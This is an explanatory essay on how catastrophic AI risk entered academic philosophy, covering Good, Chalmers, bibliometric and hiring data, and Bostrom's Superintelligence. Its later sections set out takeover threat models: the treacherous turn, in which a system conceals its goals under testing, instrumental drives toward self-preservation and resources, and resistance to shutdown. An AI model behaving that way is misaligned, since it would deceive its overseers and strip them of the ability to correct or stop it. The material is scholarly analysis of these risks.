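# How the long-term risks of advanced AI became a mainstream subject in philosophy and ethics after 2014

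## The debate before 2014 and the terms it uses

Long-term AI risk is the possibility that future AI systems, more capable than people, will escape human control and do damage from which humanity never recovers. The worry is about as old as the computer. In 1951 the mathematician Alan Turing wrote that people should at some stage expect machines "to take control". *AI Risk & Opportunity*, which Luke Muehlhauser wrote as lukeprog (2012), includes that line in a timeline of early ideas. For the next six decades after Turing, the subject interested mostly novelists, futurists, a handful of academics and members of online forums. Since 2014, when the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, it has appeared in philosophy journals, job advertisements, government speeches and opinion polls. The central argument had been in print for about half a century by then, so its invention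 cannot explain why the subject spread.

### The terms

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of an equally permanent loss of humanity's prospects. The usual definition comes from *Existential Risks* (Bostrom 2002) and covers outcomes that would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". A nuclear war that killed a billion people would not meet this definition if the survivors could rebuild, but a world dictatorship that nobody could ever overthrow might, even if it killed no one. The second half of the definition is harder to apply because people first have to agree on what humanity's prospects are.

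Superintelligence means an intellect much better than the best human minds in practically every field. Such a system would outdo the best chemists, generals and negotiators at their own work, so a chess program that beats every grandmaster does not qualify. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is a lower threshold. It means AI that matches people across most cognitive work, so that one system could both keep a firm's accounts and draft its contracts. Definitions of AGI vary a good deal, and a forecast of its arrival means little unless the forecaster specifies one.

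Alignment is the task of making an AI system pursue the goals and values that its makers or users intend. A system told to reduce customer complaints would be misaligned if it hid the complaints form, because it would lower the number of complaints without fixing what customers complain about. Burden and colleagues (2023), in *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, define an aligned system as one that behaves according to the values of a particular person, an institution or humanity as a whole. By that definition, a system that behaves according to a tyrant's values is aligned, so alignment alone does not guarantee a good outcome.

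The last two terms name research communities as much as subjects. AI safety is research on preventing harm from AI, and in practice it often focuses on catastrophic harm from future systems. A typical problem is how to build a system that does not resist its operators when they switch it off. AI ethics is research on the moral problems of AI, in practice often on harms that already occur, such as hiring software that marks down women's applications. This division comes from who took up which problem, not from the meaning of the terms, and it matters later, when the two communities compete for attention.

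### From Good to Bostrom

The statistician I. J. Good made the core argument in a 1965 article. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. Good thought human survival "depends on the early construction of an ultra-intelligent machine", according to organism.earth's collection of quotations from him. He also thought the machine would be the last invention people need to make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

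Good kept returning to that condition. In 1970, according to lukeprog, he pointed out that switching off the power might not work, since the machine could recommend who should operate it and then replace those operators with robots. He proposed an association to study the problem and hoped for a thorough discussion of safeguards by 1980.

The next landmark was *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge 1993), a paper given at a NASA-sponsored symposium by Vernor Vinge, a science-fiction writer who also taught mathematics at San Diego State University. Vinge called the arrival of greater-than-human intelligence "the Singularity", a point beyond which existing models of the future fail. He expected it between 2005 and 2030 and named human extinction as one possible result. He complained that Good had recognized the runaway but had not pursued its most disturbing consequences. Vinge did not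 think confining such an intelligence would help. He argued that if you were locked in a house by jailers who thought a million times more slowly than you, then over some years of your own time you would find advice to give them that happened to set you free.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught American writer on AI, founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, in 2000. It resembled the association Good had asked for thirty years earlier, but its original mission was very different. According to Burden and colleagues, it first set out to build advanced AI safely and only later turned to the dangers of anyone building it. Yudkowsky called the kind of system he aimed for "Friendly AI", meaning one whose actions are on the whole benevolent and good for humanity.

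Bostrom supplied the academic vocabulary. In a 2002 paper, he listed machine intelligence alongside nuclear war and nanotechnology, and suggested that whether humanity has a future may depend on how it handles such technologies. His 2003 paper *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* contained an example that later became famous, a superintelligence whose only goal is to make paperclips and which has no use for people except as material.

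### What "fringe" meant

Martin Rees, the British astronomer and later president of the Royal Society, published *Our Final Century* in 2003. Although the book itself warned of catastrophe, Rees placed Vinge and the inventor Ray Kurzweil "at the very edge (or even beyond) the visionary fringe", in a passage that Burden and colleagues quote. He then compared belief in a coming singularity with belief in the Rapture, the Christian doctrine that God will lift the faithful from the earth.

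Scholars of religion have taken the parallel with religion seriously. Geraci and Robinson describe an "Apocalyptic AI" in the work of the roboticist Hans Moravec and of Kurzweil, which borrows its structure from Jewish and Christian apocalyptic writing. In it, the body fails, the mind is uploaded into a machine, and a new world of pure computation follows. Good's argument doesn't depend on any promise of salvation or immortality, so the resemblance doesn't undermine it, but outsiders encountered the argument and these promises together. *Ripples on the Great Sea of Life* (Beard and Torres 2024) traces the first wave of research on existential risk to an openly transhumanist outlook, meaning the hope of using technology to carry people beyond their biological limits.

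Futurists also disagreed among themselves about the singularity. Maisonneuve, a Canadian magazine, reported in 2010 that Yudkowsky would challenge Kurzweil from the audience at futurist symposia, asking whether the singularity would be good or bad and what anyone could do about it, and that Kurzweil had no answer. Yudkowsky pursued the point on a mailing list he ran. Another list, for a transhumanist group called the extropians, had started in 1991 and carried hundreds of relevant discussions, but its subscribers had agreed to keep the early ones private. Philosophers who wanted to cite or refute those arguments could not have found them in a library.

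The philosopher David Chalmers listed a few academic exceptions: Bostrom, Moravec, the economist Robin Hanson and the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter, who organised symposia on superintelligent machines at Indiana in 1999 and at Stanford in 2000. By 2015 Rees's view had shifted. In *Organic Intelligence Has No Long-Term Future*, Rees (2015) wrote that concerns about advanced AI were "rising on the agenda—and rightly".

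### Chalmers's argument

Chalmers, best known for his work on consciousness, had met the word "singularity" on Yudkowsky's website in 1997 and spoke at the Singularity Institute's summit in 2009. The paper that grew out of the talk, Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, put the argument into premises so that anyone who rejected the conclusion would have to say which premise was false:

1. Human-level AI will arrive within centuries.
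2. If it arrives, AI more intelligent than the most intelligent human will follow within decades.
3. If that arrives, superintelligence will follow within decades.
4. So superintelligence will arrive within a few centuries.

Each line includes the qualification "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their ability to create other intelligent systems, such as a war, a shortage of resources, a ban, or a lack of interest.

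Chalmers mainly used brain emulation to support premise 1. He argued that the brain is a machine, that people will eventually be able to simulate it closely enough to reproduce its behaviour, and that such a simulation would be AI. This argument does not depend on whether the simulation really thinks, because he measured intelligence by behaviour alone. He also argued that since blind evolution had produced human intelligence, deliberate designers should be able to produce it faster. He gave this evolutionary argument a secondary role after Carl Shulman and Bostrom pointed out that observers will always find themselves on a planet where intelligence evolved, however rare such planets are.

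Premise 2 requires what Chalmers called an extendible method, one that its users can easily improve to get more intelligent systems. But emulation, his best route to premise 1, is not clearly extendible, because a more faithful copy of a brain is no more intelligent than the brain itself. Chalmers acknowledged this and replied that emulated researchers on fast hardware would speed up the search for an extendible method, such as machine learning.

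Premise 3 is Good's explosion, and it assumes that the gains in intelligence do not shrink too quickly. Suppose every machine can build a successor that is more intelligent by a fixed factor δ. After *n* generations, intelligence has grown by a factor of δⁿ. If superintelligence means a hundred times the human level, Chalmers's illustrative figure, reaching it takes log 100 / log δ generations, or 49 if each gain is 10 per cent. But if the first gain is 10 per cent and each later gain is half the one before, intelligence never rises more than about 21 per cent above its starting point. Chalmers ruled this out with an assumption he called the proportionality thesis, which holds that increases in intelligence bring proportionate increases in the ability to design intelligent systems. In its defence, he observed that Turing was only modestly more able than an average person, yet designed a computer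 where the average person would have designed nothing important. The analogy is not strong, because the computer was not more intelligent than Turing.

He also tried to make the argument work without assuming that intelligence is a single measurable thing. He argued that it requires only an ability that can be used to increase itself, as programming skill might be, and whose growth brings growth in other abilities that people care about. He left open whether greater skill at programming would bring greater skill at science or war.

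Whether a superintelligence would be dangerous depends on what it would value. Chalmers thought that if a system valued scientific progress and was merely neutral about human existence, people could not expect to survive in the long run. This danger could be avoided if Immanuel Kant was right that a fully rational being is also a moral one, since greater intelligence might then bring greater goodness. Chalmers leaned towards David Hume's view that any degree of rationality can go with any values, but said he could not be certain.

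### The symposium and its limits

The *Journal of Consciousness Studies* had published the paper, and after a 2010 conference its guest editor, Uziel Awret, agreed with Chalmers to solicit replies, which filled two special issues. Awret (2012), in *Introduction*, credited Chalmers with the first detailed and comprehensive philosophical analysis of the idea. Chalmers, in *The Singularity: A Reply*, counted 26 contributions, whose authors included nine academic philosophers and eight AI researchers. By his rough tally, four endorsed a singularity as likely, eleven or so were sympathetic, three were mildly sceptical and about seven rejected it outright. He found that only three of those seven engaged with his premises in detail. The tally is not a poll of either profession, because Awret had invited many of the contributors, several of them long-standing advocates.

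The subjects of the articles may partly explain why no field followed. Twelve dealt mainly with whether a singularity or AI would come at all. Others took up consciousness, personal identity, science fiction or theology, and only three were mainly about how to handle a singularity if it came. Chalmers had devoted a large part of the original paper to uploading, the transfer of a mind to a computer, which suited a journal about consciousness but was a poor basis for research on controlling machines. His forecasts also removed any urgency, since he put the chance of human-level AI before 2100 at somewhat over one half and said he would be surprised to see it within three decades. Earlier, bolder forecasts had not helped the subject's reputation. Good had thought an ultraintelligent machine more likely than not before 2000, and in 1996 Yudkowsky had predicted a singularity by 2021, an estimate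 he later dropped.

Chalmers said that if there was even a 1 per cent chance of a singularity in the next century, at least a hundred people should be thinking hard about it. But each contributor to the symposium was expected to write only one article for the journal, and the symposium gave graduate students no reason to write a thesis on the subject.

### Four tests of "mainstream"

The word "mainstream" is vague enough to fit almost any account of the change, so it helps to set criteria that the subject would mostly not have met in 2013.

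- Philosophers publish on the subject in general philosophy journals, where the referees have no special sympathy for it. Chalmers's paper appeared in a journal on consciousness, and Bostrom's 2002 paper in the *Journal of Evolution and Technology*, a specialist outlet.
- Universities and other employers advertise posts for the work. A person can then make a career of it without first winning over a private patron.
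- Governments or international bodies act, by spending money, founding an office or making a rule. Chalmers had only a conversation to report: cadets and staff at the West Point military academy told him that the United States would not block such research, for fear that a foreign power would get there first.
- Critics feel obliged to answer. Comparing a view with the Rapture dismisses it, and a solicited commentary shows that an editor was interested. The test is whether people who think the view wrong, and whom nobody has asked, spend effort on showing why.

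All four measure attention, which is different from belief. The symposium's seven outright sceptics gave the idea their time and rejected it. An argument is sound if its premises are true and its conclusion follows from them, regardless of how many people are listening. Good's reasoning was as sound in 1965, when few academics took notice, as it was in 2012, when two issues of a journal debated it. People can also become more convinced of an idea after rejecting an argument they once relied on. Yudkowsky based his forecast for 2021 on extrapolating the speed of computer hardware, and he later rejected that reasoning while growing more worried about the machines.

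## How much research and hiring have grown

Publication and employment are the easiest of the four tests to apply, because anyone with a database can count papers and job advertisements. Both counts have grown steeply from almost nothing. But most of what the researchers counted covers a broader subject than the risk of losing control of AI.

### Papers on existential risk

The largest count covers every kind of global catastrophe. For *The state of global catastrophic risk research* (2025), Jehn, Engler and colleagues searched OpenAlex, a free catalogue of scholarly work, in July 2024 for documents containing "existential risk" or "global catastrophic risk". The second term is wider and includes disasters that kill a large fraction of humanity without ending it. The search returned 3,437 documents, but many were irrelevant because authors also use "existential risk" for threats to a single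 patient or industry.

To sort the documents, Jehn and colleagues used bibliographic coupling, a method that treats two documents as similar when they cite the same works. Rare shared references count for more than common ones. If 200 documents in the set cite Bostrom's 2002 paper, it adds only 1/200 to the link between any two of them, while a work cited by only two documents adds 1/2. Roughly half of the documents shared too few references with the rest to enter the network of links. Software divided the network into clusters. The researchers, who all had experience in the field, then read titles and abstracts, removed the clusters on unrelated subjects and kept 1,105 documents in ten clusters, including AI, climate change, pandemics and food security.

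The field produced about 10 documents in 2010 and more than 150 in 2023. These figures include some false positives and papers that mention catastrophe only in passing, but the trend is probably real, since a separate bibliography whose entries researchers tagged by hand shows it too. Output dipped in 2020, although scientific output as a whole did not. Papers on pandemics increased that year while every other cluster shrank or stayed the same size, and Jehn and colleagues suggest that researchers had turned to COVID-19.

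AI accounts for around a quarter of each year's publications, more than any other single hazard. That means two or three papers in 2010 and just under 40 in 2023. The clusters have kept fairly similar shares since 2010, so the number of AI papers grew roughly in line with the rest of the field. A cause specific to AI, such as the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, would not explain why interest in subjects such as food supply after a volcanic eruption also grew over the same period. The AI cluster also includes papers arguing that the risk is overstated, and others on near-term harms or the moral status of digital minds.

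Authors in the United States and the United Kingdom contribute around 60 per cent of this literature. About three quarters of all authors are men, and none of the ten most prolific is a woman. Small groups write most of the papers in the clusters on food security and on the field's foundations. Authorship in the AI cluster is less concentrated, which suggests that its growth is not just a few enthusiasts publishing more.

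OpenAlex also misses much of the technical research on AGI, which appears on websites such as the AI Alignment Forum and never enters a scholarly catalogue. The count therefore understates how much people have written about AI risk, but it is a fair guide to how much of that writing an academic would normally come across.

### Ten papers, 150 papers and the rest of philosophy

Output grew from 10 documents to 150 over thirteen years, or about 23 per cent a year, doubling roughly every three years and four months. Its share of philosophy depends on how much philosophers publish. Suppose, for illustration, that they published a constant 15,000 articles, chapters and books a year between 2010 and 2023.

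Assuming that philosophy produces 15,000 publications a year, documents on existential and global catastrophic risk would have made up one in 1,500 of the field's publications in 2010 and one in 100 in 2023 if philosophers had written all of these documents. The quarter that concerns AI would have made up about one in 400 in 2023. Assuming a total of 5,000 publications instead triples these shares, and assuming 30,000 halves them. The true shares are lower because climate scientists, agricultural researchers and engineers wrote many of the 150 documents published in 2023.

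On any of these assumptions, fewer than 1% of philosophy publications in 2023 were about catastrophic risk from AI, up from almost none. The subject had not taken over philosophy, but it was not necessarily fringe either, since most specialities would probably look small by the same measure.

### What the peer-reviewed papers contain

*AI going rogue?* (Bareis, Ackerl and Heil 2026) used stricter criteria and found 81 papers from all years, only about twice as many as the broader count by Jehn and colleagues implies for 2023 alone. Its three authors searched Scopus and Web of Science, two databases that index selected journals, in September 2024 and found 188 papers after removing duplicates. They kept 110 after reading the abstracts. At least two of them then read each remaining paper, and they dropped another 29 that did not meet their criteria, chiefly that existential risk from AI be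 the main subject.

Bareis and colleagues criticised much of what they read. A considerable proportion of the papers tie the loss of control to consciousness, sentience or self-awareness without showing that a machine could have them. Harvey, for example, holds that AI will develop motivations as it becomes aware of its own mortality. Many papers move from AI to AGI without defining AGI. Many also make numerical forecasts, such as Turchin's 5 per cent probability of AGI within the next few years, and Bareis and colleagues argue that such figures make guesswork look precise. Almost none discuss the chips, money, infrastructure and politics on which any future AI would depend. Bareis and colleagues conclude that policymakers should not give these scenarios priority over harms that AI already causes.

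The complaint about consciousness applies to the papers that rely on machines being conscious, but it does not affect the older argument from Good and Chalmers, which requires only that machines behave intelligently. The complaint about chips and money is harder to answer. Chalmers listed a shortage of resources among the things that could stop an intelligence explosion, but he did not estimate how likely it was, and a paper that gives a date for superintelligence should explain where the computing power will come from.

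Bareis and colleagues describe how common the faults are with phrases such as "many papers" and "a considerable proportion", so a reader cannot tell whether the weak papers make up a fifth of the sample or most of it. They also admit that their two databases do not cover every scientific view and that critics seem to publish elsewhere, which would tilt the sample towards people who believe in the risk. Computer scientists and engineers wrote most of the 81 papers, and analytic philosophers wrote some of the rest, so growth in papers on AI risk is weak evidence about philosophy in particular.

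### Job advertisements

Hiring is a more direct test of what philosophy departments want. In June 2026 Charles Lassiter, a philosopher at Gonzaga University in the United States, published a count of job advertisements, *AI in the philosophy job market* (Lassiter, 2026). He used Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet 4.6 to search PhilJobs, the main site for academic philosophy posts in the English-speaking world, from 2013 onwards. The search terms included AI, machine learning, neural networks, robotics and language models. The share of advertisements that mentioned any of these among the specialisations sought rose from about 1 per cent in 2013 to 16 per cent in 2025.

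AI's share of advertised posts peaked in 2020, fell, and did not recover until 2023. Lassiter attributes the peak partly to OpenAI's language model GPT-3, which came out that year and got a lot of press. The share was lower in 2021 and 2022 because departments advertised more posts of other kinds as they recovered from the pandemic, while the number of AI posts stayed about the same.

After removing the errors found in an audit, Lassiter estimated that about 11 per cent of the remaining AI advertisements still did not belong in the count, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 6 to 19 per cent. Most of these date from 2013 to 2018, so removing them would make the growth steeper. The keyword search also missed perhaps 100 to 280 AI advertisements over the whole period. Lassiter puts the uncertainty from both kinds of error at 10 to 15 per cent in any given year. If this means 10 to 15 per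 cent of the count, the 2025 share is somewhere between 14 and 18 per cent.

Junior posts, which include postdoctoral, fixed-term and tenure-track jobs, have made up more than half of the AI posts since 2015. Lassiter interprets this as a long-term investment by departments. The tenure-track jobs are better evidence of that, because they can lead to a permanent position, and 2016 was the last full year in which fixed-term AI posts outnumbered tenure-track ones. Employers in the United States, the Netherlands and Hong Kong stand out, but the data cannot be used to rank employers worldwide because universities in many other countries advertise mainly on their own national systems.

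Lassiter did the count at the request of the editor of Daily Nous, a news site for philosophers. Introducing Lassiter's *AI in the Philosophy Job Market* there, the editor warned that much of the activity was "catch-up", as the philosophy of AI draws level with older applied fields such as bioethics. The philosopher Brian Leiter, who read the same data as showing that more than 20 per cent of advertisements now mention AI, was gloomier. *The demand for philosophy of AI in job ads is as huge as you thought it was* (2026) predicts that departments will make many weak appointments, because few philosophers have expertise in the area. The two views are compatible, since a field can catch up by hiring people who are not yet very good at it. Those people will then publish and teach in the subject for decades.

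### How much of this concerns catastrophe

A job in the philosophy of AI may have nothing to do with catastrophic risk. Lassiter sorted the advertisements by areas such as ethics, mind and logic, and none of the listed search terms refers specifically to extinction or loss of control. Lassiter found that the original list had left out "algorithmic fairness", "explainability" and "trustworthy AI", which belong mainly to research on systems already in use.

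The advertisements can be very broad. LSE's *Open Position* (2025), for an assistant professor at the London School of Economics, asks for research with a "substantial connection" to AI and gives logic, the philosophy of science, moral and political philosophy and the philosophy of law as examples. A logician who does no work on superintelligence could apply. According to Daily Nous' *The Demand for "AI & Philosophy" Hires & Expertise*, administrators hope that a topical subject will bring in students and research money. Neither motive requires an interest in whether AI might end humanity. The 16 per cent is therefore an upper limit on the share of posts concerned with catastrophe, and the true share is probably much lower.

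Guido Löhr and Vincent Müller founded the journal *Philosophy of AI*, together with a society of the same name, at a conference in Erlangen in December 2023. Its first volume came out in 2025. In *Editorial of the Inaugural Volume of "Philosophy of AI"*, Löhr (2025) explained that existing journals such as *Minds and Machines* and *AI & Society* cover much more than AI or much more than philosophy. He also pointed to new professorships, research centres and degree programmes, and wrote that the philosophy of AI is "no longer a niche topic". Löhr could be expected to hold this view as a founder of the journal, but the job data also support it.

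Seven of the eleven articles in that first volume concern existential risk from AI. Six of the seven belong to a single exchange, in which Herman Cappelen, Simon Goldstein and John Hawthorne set out the ways humanity might survive advanced AI, four sets of commentators respond, and the three reply. The seventh, by Andrea Sauchelli, asks whether future AI systems might count as part of "us". If they did, it would not obviously be an extinction if they replaced biological humans. The remaining articles discuss responsible decision-making and whether language models can refer to things. If the exchange counts as one item, existential risk is a prominent subject in the journal but does not dominate it. With so few articles, one more symposium on another topic would change the proportion substantially.

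### Philosophers in AI companies

Some philosophers have left universities for the companies that build AI. Daily Nous' *Philosophers Working in or with AI Firms & Organizations* (March 2026, updated in July) lists five at Anthropic, including Amanda Askell, Joe Carlsmith and Harvey Lederman. Lederman announced a move there to work on "alignment and character". The list also includes five at Google DeepMind, among them Iason Gabriel and Atoosa Kasirzadeh, and a few at non-profit organisations. Readers added more than a dozen people in the comments.

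Their jobs vary as much as the university posts do. Beba Cibralic works on AI governance and safety at the RAND Corporation, a research institute, while Robert Long runs Eleos AI, which studies whether AI systems could have wellbeing. Chalmers also mentioned a copyright lawyer and someone who models chip designs. As a part-time consultant, Samuel Elgin gives a model a moral dilemma, challenges the weak points in its answer and writes up how well it reasoned. Cycorp, a company that spent decades trying to encode common sense in formal logic, hired philosophers as "ontological engineers" long before anyone worked on aligning chatbots.

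In the summer of 2026 the press made this into a much bigger story. *Philosophy Now* reported a "jobs bonanza", and Steinbauer (2026), in *August/September 2026*, supported it with figures from the Federal Reserve Bank of New York: in 2024, 5.1 per cent of American philosophy graduates were unemployed, against 7 per cent of computer science graduates. According to Northeastern University's *Why big AI labs are hiring so many philosophers*, The Economist used the same figures. They cover graduates in every line of work, so they are not evidence that AI companies hired any of them. The New York Times ran a feature on "the revenge of the philosophy major". Max DuBoff, a reader commenting on Daily Nous' *NYT: "The Revenge of the Philosophy Major"* (2026), complained that the feature began with undergraduate degrees and then discussed only people with doctorates.

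Other writers disputed such reports. The Washington Times played down reports of $400,000 salaries, according to *Media Report on AI and Philosophy* (2026). The philosopher Luciano Floridi told The Economist that departments were "haemorrhaging" staff to the industry. Leiter Reports' *Why AI companies are hiring philosophers* (2026) called this nonsense, since philosophy still has far more people with doctorates than jobs, and asked for figures. Aaron Kagan, who has a doctorate in philosophy and cognitive science and has worked at Google and Meta, challenged the reports of a new career path in a guest post for Daily Nous, *The Philosophy Job Market Deepfake* (Kagan). Daily Nous's list, including its readers' additions, has about thirty people. It is surely incomplete, but it would have to be missing a great many names for the departures to drain the whole profession.

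## Bostrom's Superintelligence and the popular books after it

In 2010 Chalmers asked whether superintelligence would arrive, and many of the replies to him focused on that question. Bostrom (2014) gave it only a couple of the fifteen chapters in *Superintelligence* and spent most of the others on what would happen afterwards and what people could do beforehand. The book opens with a fable about sparrows who decide that an owl would be a great help with building nests. One sparrow suggests learning to tame owls before bringing one home. The elder replies that taming an owl sounds very difficult, so they should start by finding an owl egg. Bostrom dedicated the book to the sparrow who suggested learning to tame owls first, and to his followers.

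Bostrom also dropped the word "singularity", which he thought had acquired an "almost millenarian" aura. Along with it he dropped much of what had prompted Rees's comparison with the Rapture. He thought superintelligence was somewhat likely to arrive this century, but he did not claim that AI was close. He wrote in the preface that many of his points were "probably wrong", though he thought the usual view, that people could safely ignore the subject for now, was worse.

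### From human-level AI to a decisive advantage

Bostrom considered five routes to superintelligence: AI software, whole brain emulation, biological enhancement (by selecting embryos, for example), links between brains and computers, and better networks and organisations of people. He thought software and emulation could produce much greater intelligence than the other three. Because there are several routes, failure in one, such as in brain scanning, is only weak evidence that superintelligence won't be reached.

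He then asked how fast a system would go from roughly human ability to superintelligence, a period he called the takeoff. His formula was:

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimization power is the skilled effort that goes into improving the system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. If outside programmers supply a steady effort and recalcitrance stays constant, intelligence grows at a constant rate. Once the system does most of the work of improving itself, the effort grows along with its intelligence. If *I* is intelligence, *R* is recalcitrance and the effort is *cI*, where *c* is a constant, then d*I*/d*t* = *cI*/*R*. Intelligence then grows exponentially if *R* stays constant, and faster still if *R* falls as *I* rises. If *R* rises in proportion to *I*, intelligence grows at a constant rate again. In Chalmers's example, where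 each gain is half the one before, recalcitrance rises steeply.

Bostrom thought a takeoff lasting decades was unlikely and expected one lasting between days and a few years. The formula shows what people disagree about, but it could not settle the disagreement because nobody could measure the recalcitrance of a machine that did not exist.

The speed of takeoff matters because it affects whether one project can gain a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead large enough to let it dominate the world. A project with a six-month lead would finish a week-long takeoff before its nearest rival began, but in a thirty-year takeoff the two would be at nearly the same stage throughout and have plenty of time to copy, spy or negotiate. Bostrom called the result of a successful bid for dominance a singleton, a single decision-maker with no serious opposition. He also wrote a chapter on futures in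 which no project wins. His main worries there were economic, such as wages falling below what people need to live on once employers can copy digital workers cheaply.

### What a superintelligence would want

Whether this is alarming depends on whether very intelligent machines would also be kind. Bostrom's argument that they might not be rests on two theses he had already published in the journal *Minds and Machines*. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, defined the orthogonality thesis as the claim that almost any level of intelligence could, in principle, go with almost any final goal, meaning a goal an agent pursues for its own sake. He used "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and working out means to ends.

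That narrow definition protects the thesis from many objections in moral philosophy. Bostrom answered the Kantian view, which Chalmers could not rule out, by arguing that a machine could be superb at planning and still lack whatever faculty grasps moral facts, even if those facts are objective and anyone who fully grasps them must act on them. He borrowed the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about his future pains except those that will fall on a Tuesday. Such a man may be irrational, but he could still plan very well. Hume's view that beliefs alone never motivate anyone would also support the thesis, but Bostrom did not need it. He argued that it would be enough if a strong standing desire could outweigh whatever motivation beliefs supply.

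Bostrom allowed some exceptions. A very simple system could not hold a very complicated goal, and a mind that badly wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. Stuart Armstrong, his colleague at Oxford, defended a narrower version of the thesis in *General Purpose Intelligence*, arguing that superintelligent agents with essentially arbitrary goals can exist in our universe.

The orthogonality thesis is about which agents are possible, so it does not show that an agent with bad goals is likely. Bostrom expected trouble because he thought a machine that only calculates digits of pi is probably easier to build than one that values human welfare. That is a guess about engineering, and the size of the risk depends on it at least as much as on the thesis.

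The second thesis, instrumental convergence, holds that some intermediate aims help with so many final goals that many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. Bostrom listed five:

- self-preservation, because an agent that no longer exists can do nothing for its goal;
- keeping its final goals unchanged, because a future self with other goals would work for those instead;
- greater intelligence, which improves its decisions;
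- better technology, which gets more out of the same materials;
- more resources.

Bostrom credited the underlying idea to two 2008 papers by the AI researcher Stephen Omohundro, who wrote about "basic AI drives". Bostrom disliked the word "drive" because it suggests an urge. He pointed out that people have no drive to file their tax returns, even though filing helps them with almost anything else they want to do.

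This thesis has exceptions as well. An agent might change its own goals so that others can trust it as a partner. An agent without advanced technology, or one with equally strong competitors, might lose more than it gains by seizing resources. The case for unlimited expansion is strongest for a singleton that can easily reach other planets. To that extent, the second thesis depends on the earlier claim about a decisive advantage, and an argument against a fast takeoff weakens both.

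### Why tests and instructions might fail

Bostrom argued that giving a machine a good goal may not make it safe, because it could achieve the goal as stated in a way that the people who stated it would hate. He called this perverse instantiation. In one of his examples, a system's goal is to make its project's sponsor happy. At first it can only do this by being helpful, charming and profitable. Later it works out that electrodes in the pleasure centres of the sponsor's brain would achieve the goal more reliably.

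Another precaution is to test the machine while it is still weak. Bostrom described how this could fail through what he called the treacherous turn, in a passage that a university course page reprints as *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*. In his scenario, driverless cars have fewer accidents and military drones hit fewer bystanders as their software improves over some decades. People conclude from good data that smarter AI is safer. A team then builds a general system, watches its behavior improve in a sealed test environment, and releases it. Once the system is too strong for anyone to stop, it starts to pursue its real goal.

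An observation supports one hypothesis over another only if it is more likely under the first. A friendly system would behave well in the test, and so would an unfriendly one that understood its position. Good behaviour is therefore weak evidence of which one the team has built. The unfriendly system need not have planned any deceit. In Bostrom's example, a system meant to make its sponsor happy behaves well until it thinks of implanting electrodes in the sponsor's brain. Bostrom's claim is also hard to refute, since years of good behaviour are what it predicts. It is strongest for systems clever enough to conceal their aims, because a less capable one might give itself away.

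Bostrom sorted the remaining precautions into two groups. Capability control limits what a system can do, for example by sealing it off from the world ("boxing"), rewarding it for cooperation, deliberately weakening it, or installing tripwires that shut it down if it behaves suspiciously. He thought these measures could only help for a while. Motivation selection tries to shape what the system wants. Programmers could write the values down, give the system very modest ambitions, start from a mind whose motives are already acceptable and make it more intelligent, or tell the system how to work out the right values for itself. His main example of this last approach came from Yudkowsky, who had proposed that AI should carry out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more the people they wished to be. According to Burden and colleagues, Yudkowsky left many questions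 open, including how much agreement among people his proposal requires.

### The paperclip factory

Bostrom's paperclip example from 2003 shows what each premise contributes. A company tells a superintelligent system to make as many paperclips as possible. Orthogonality explains why the system might keep this goal however intelligent it becomes. Without that premise, people could hope that the system would recognize the goal as silly and drop it. Instrumental convergence explains why the system harms people even though its goal doesn't mention them and it need not hate them. The managers might switch it off, and their bodies contain matter that it could use. Without this premise, the company would simply produce a lot of paperclips. The decisive advantage explains why the managers cannot stop the system, and the treacherous turn explains why their tests gave no warning.

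Asking for less does not clearly solve the problem. Burden and colleagues consider an order for one million paperclips followed by a safe shutdown. The system can never be completely certain that it has counted correctly, so it has a reason to keep counting and to turn more and more of the planet into counting equipment. Bostrom had made the same point about an order for 32, provided that the agent gives up nothing it cares about by checking further. The example also assumes that the system maximises expected utility, meaning it always takes the action with the best average result by its own measure. Burden and colleagues observe that people do not obviously behave like this and that it is unclear whether an advanced AI would.

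### What the book added

Most of these ideas were in print before 2014, and general readers could already buy a book on the danger, James Barrat's *Our Final Invention*, which an American trade publisher released in October 2013. But the earlier writings were scattered, so defenders could always tell a critic that the best version of the argument was somewhere else. Bostrom's contribution was to put the whole chain of argument in one book, with endnotes, published by Oxford University Press.

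The phrase "the control problem" and the names of the failures gave later writers a shared vocabulary and broke a vague worry into questions that philosophers or mathematicians could work on. One was how to build a machine that lets people switch it off. As Burden and colleagues report, Nate Soares and others later showed that no value for the machine's utility from shutdown works well. If the value is too low, the machine resists. If it is too high, the machine tries to get its overseers to press the button. If the machine is indifferent, it has a reason to take large gambles, since it loses nothing by being shut down when they go wrong.

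People also began to teach the argument. *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"*, an argument map from a university seminar, sets it out premise by premise. In the map, Bostrom's conclusion is that existential catastrophe is "a plausible default outcome" of an intelligence explosion, not that it is certain. Scholars still cite the book. For example, *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) refers to it alongside Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book and quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell.

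The book sold well for a university press title and reached 17th on the New York Times science bestseller list for August 2014. Elon Musk and Bill Gates praised it. Burden and colleagues write that the publicity may have helped bring talent and money into the field. That effect is uncertain, because machine learning was advancing quickly in the same years and would have attracted both anyway. Influential people had also encountered the ideas before publication. Bostrom's acknowledgements thank Musk, Russell, the DeepMind founders Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg, and the philosophers Daniel Dennett, Peter Singer and Parfit for discussions.

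### Searle's review and the replies

Reviewers in the general press were mostly respectful. The Economist thought much of the book was speculation built on plausible conjecture, but still found it valuable. Caspar Henderson wrote in The Guardian that existing machines were intelligent only in a limited sense, but advised against dismissing the possibility of superintelligence. Tom Chivers called the book "a hard read" in the Telegraph.

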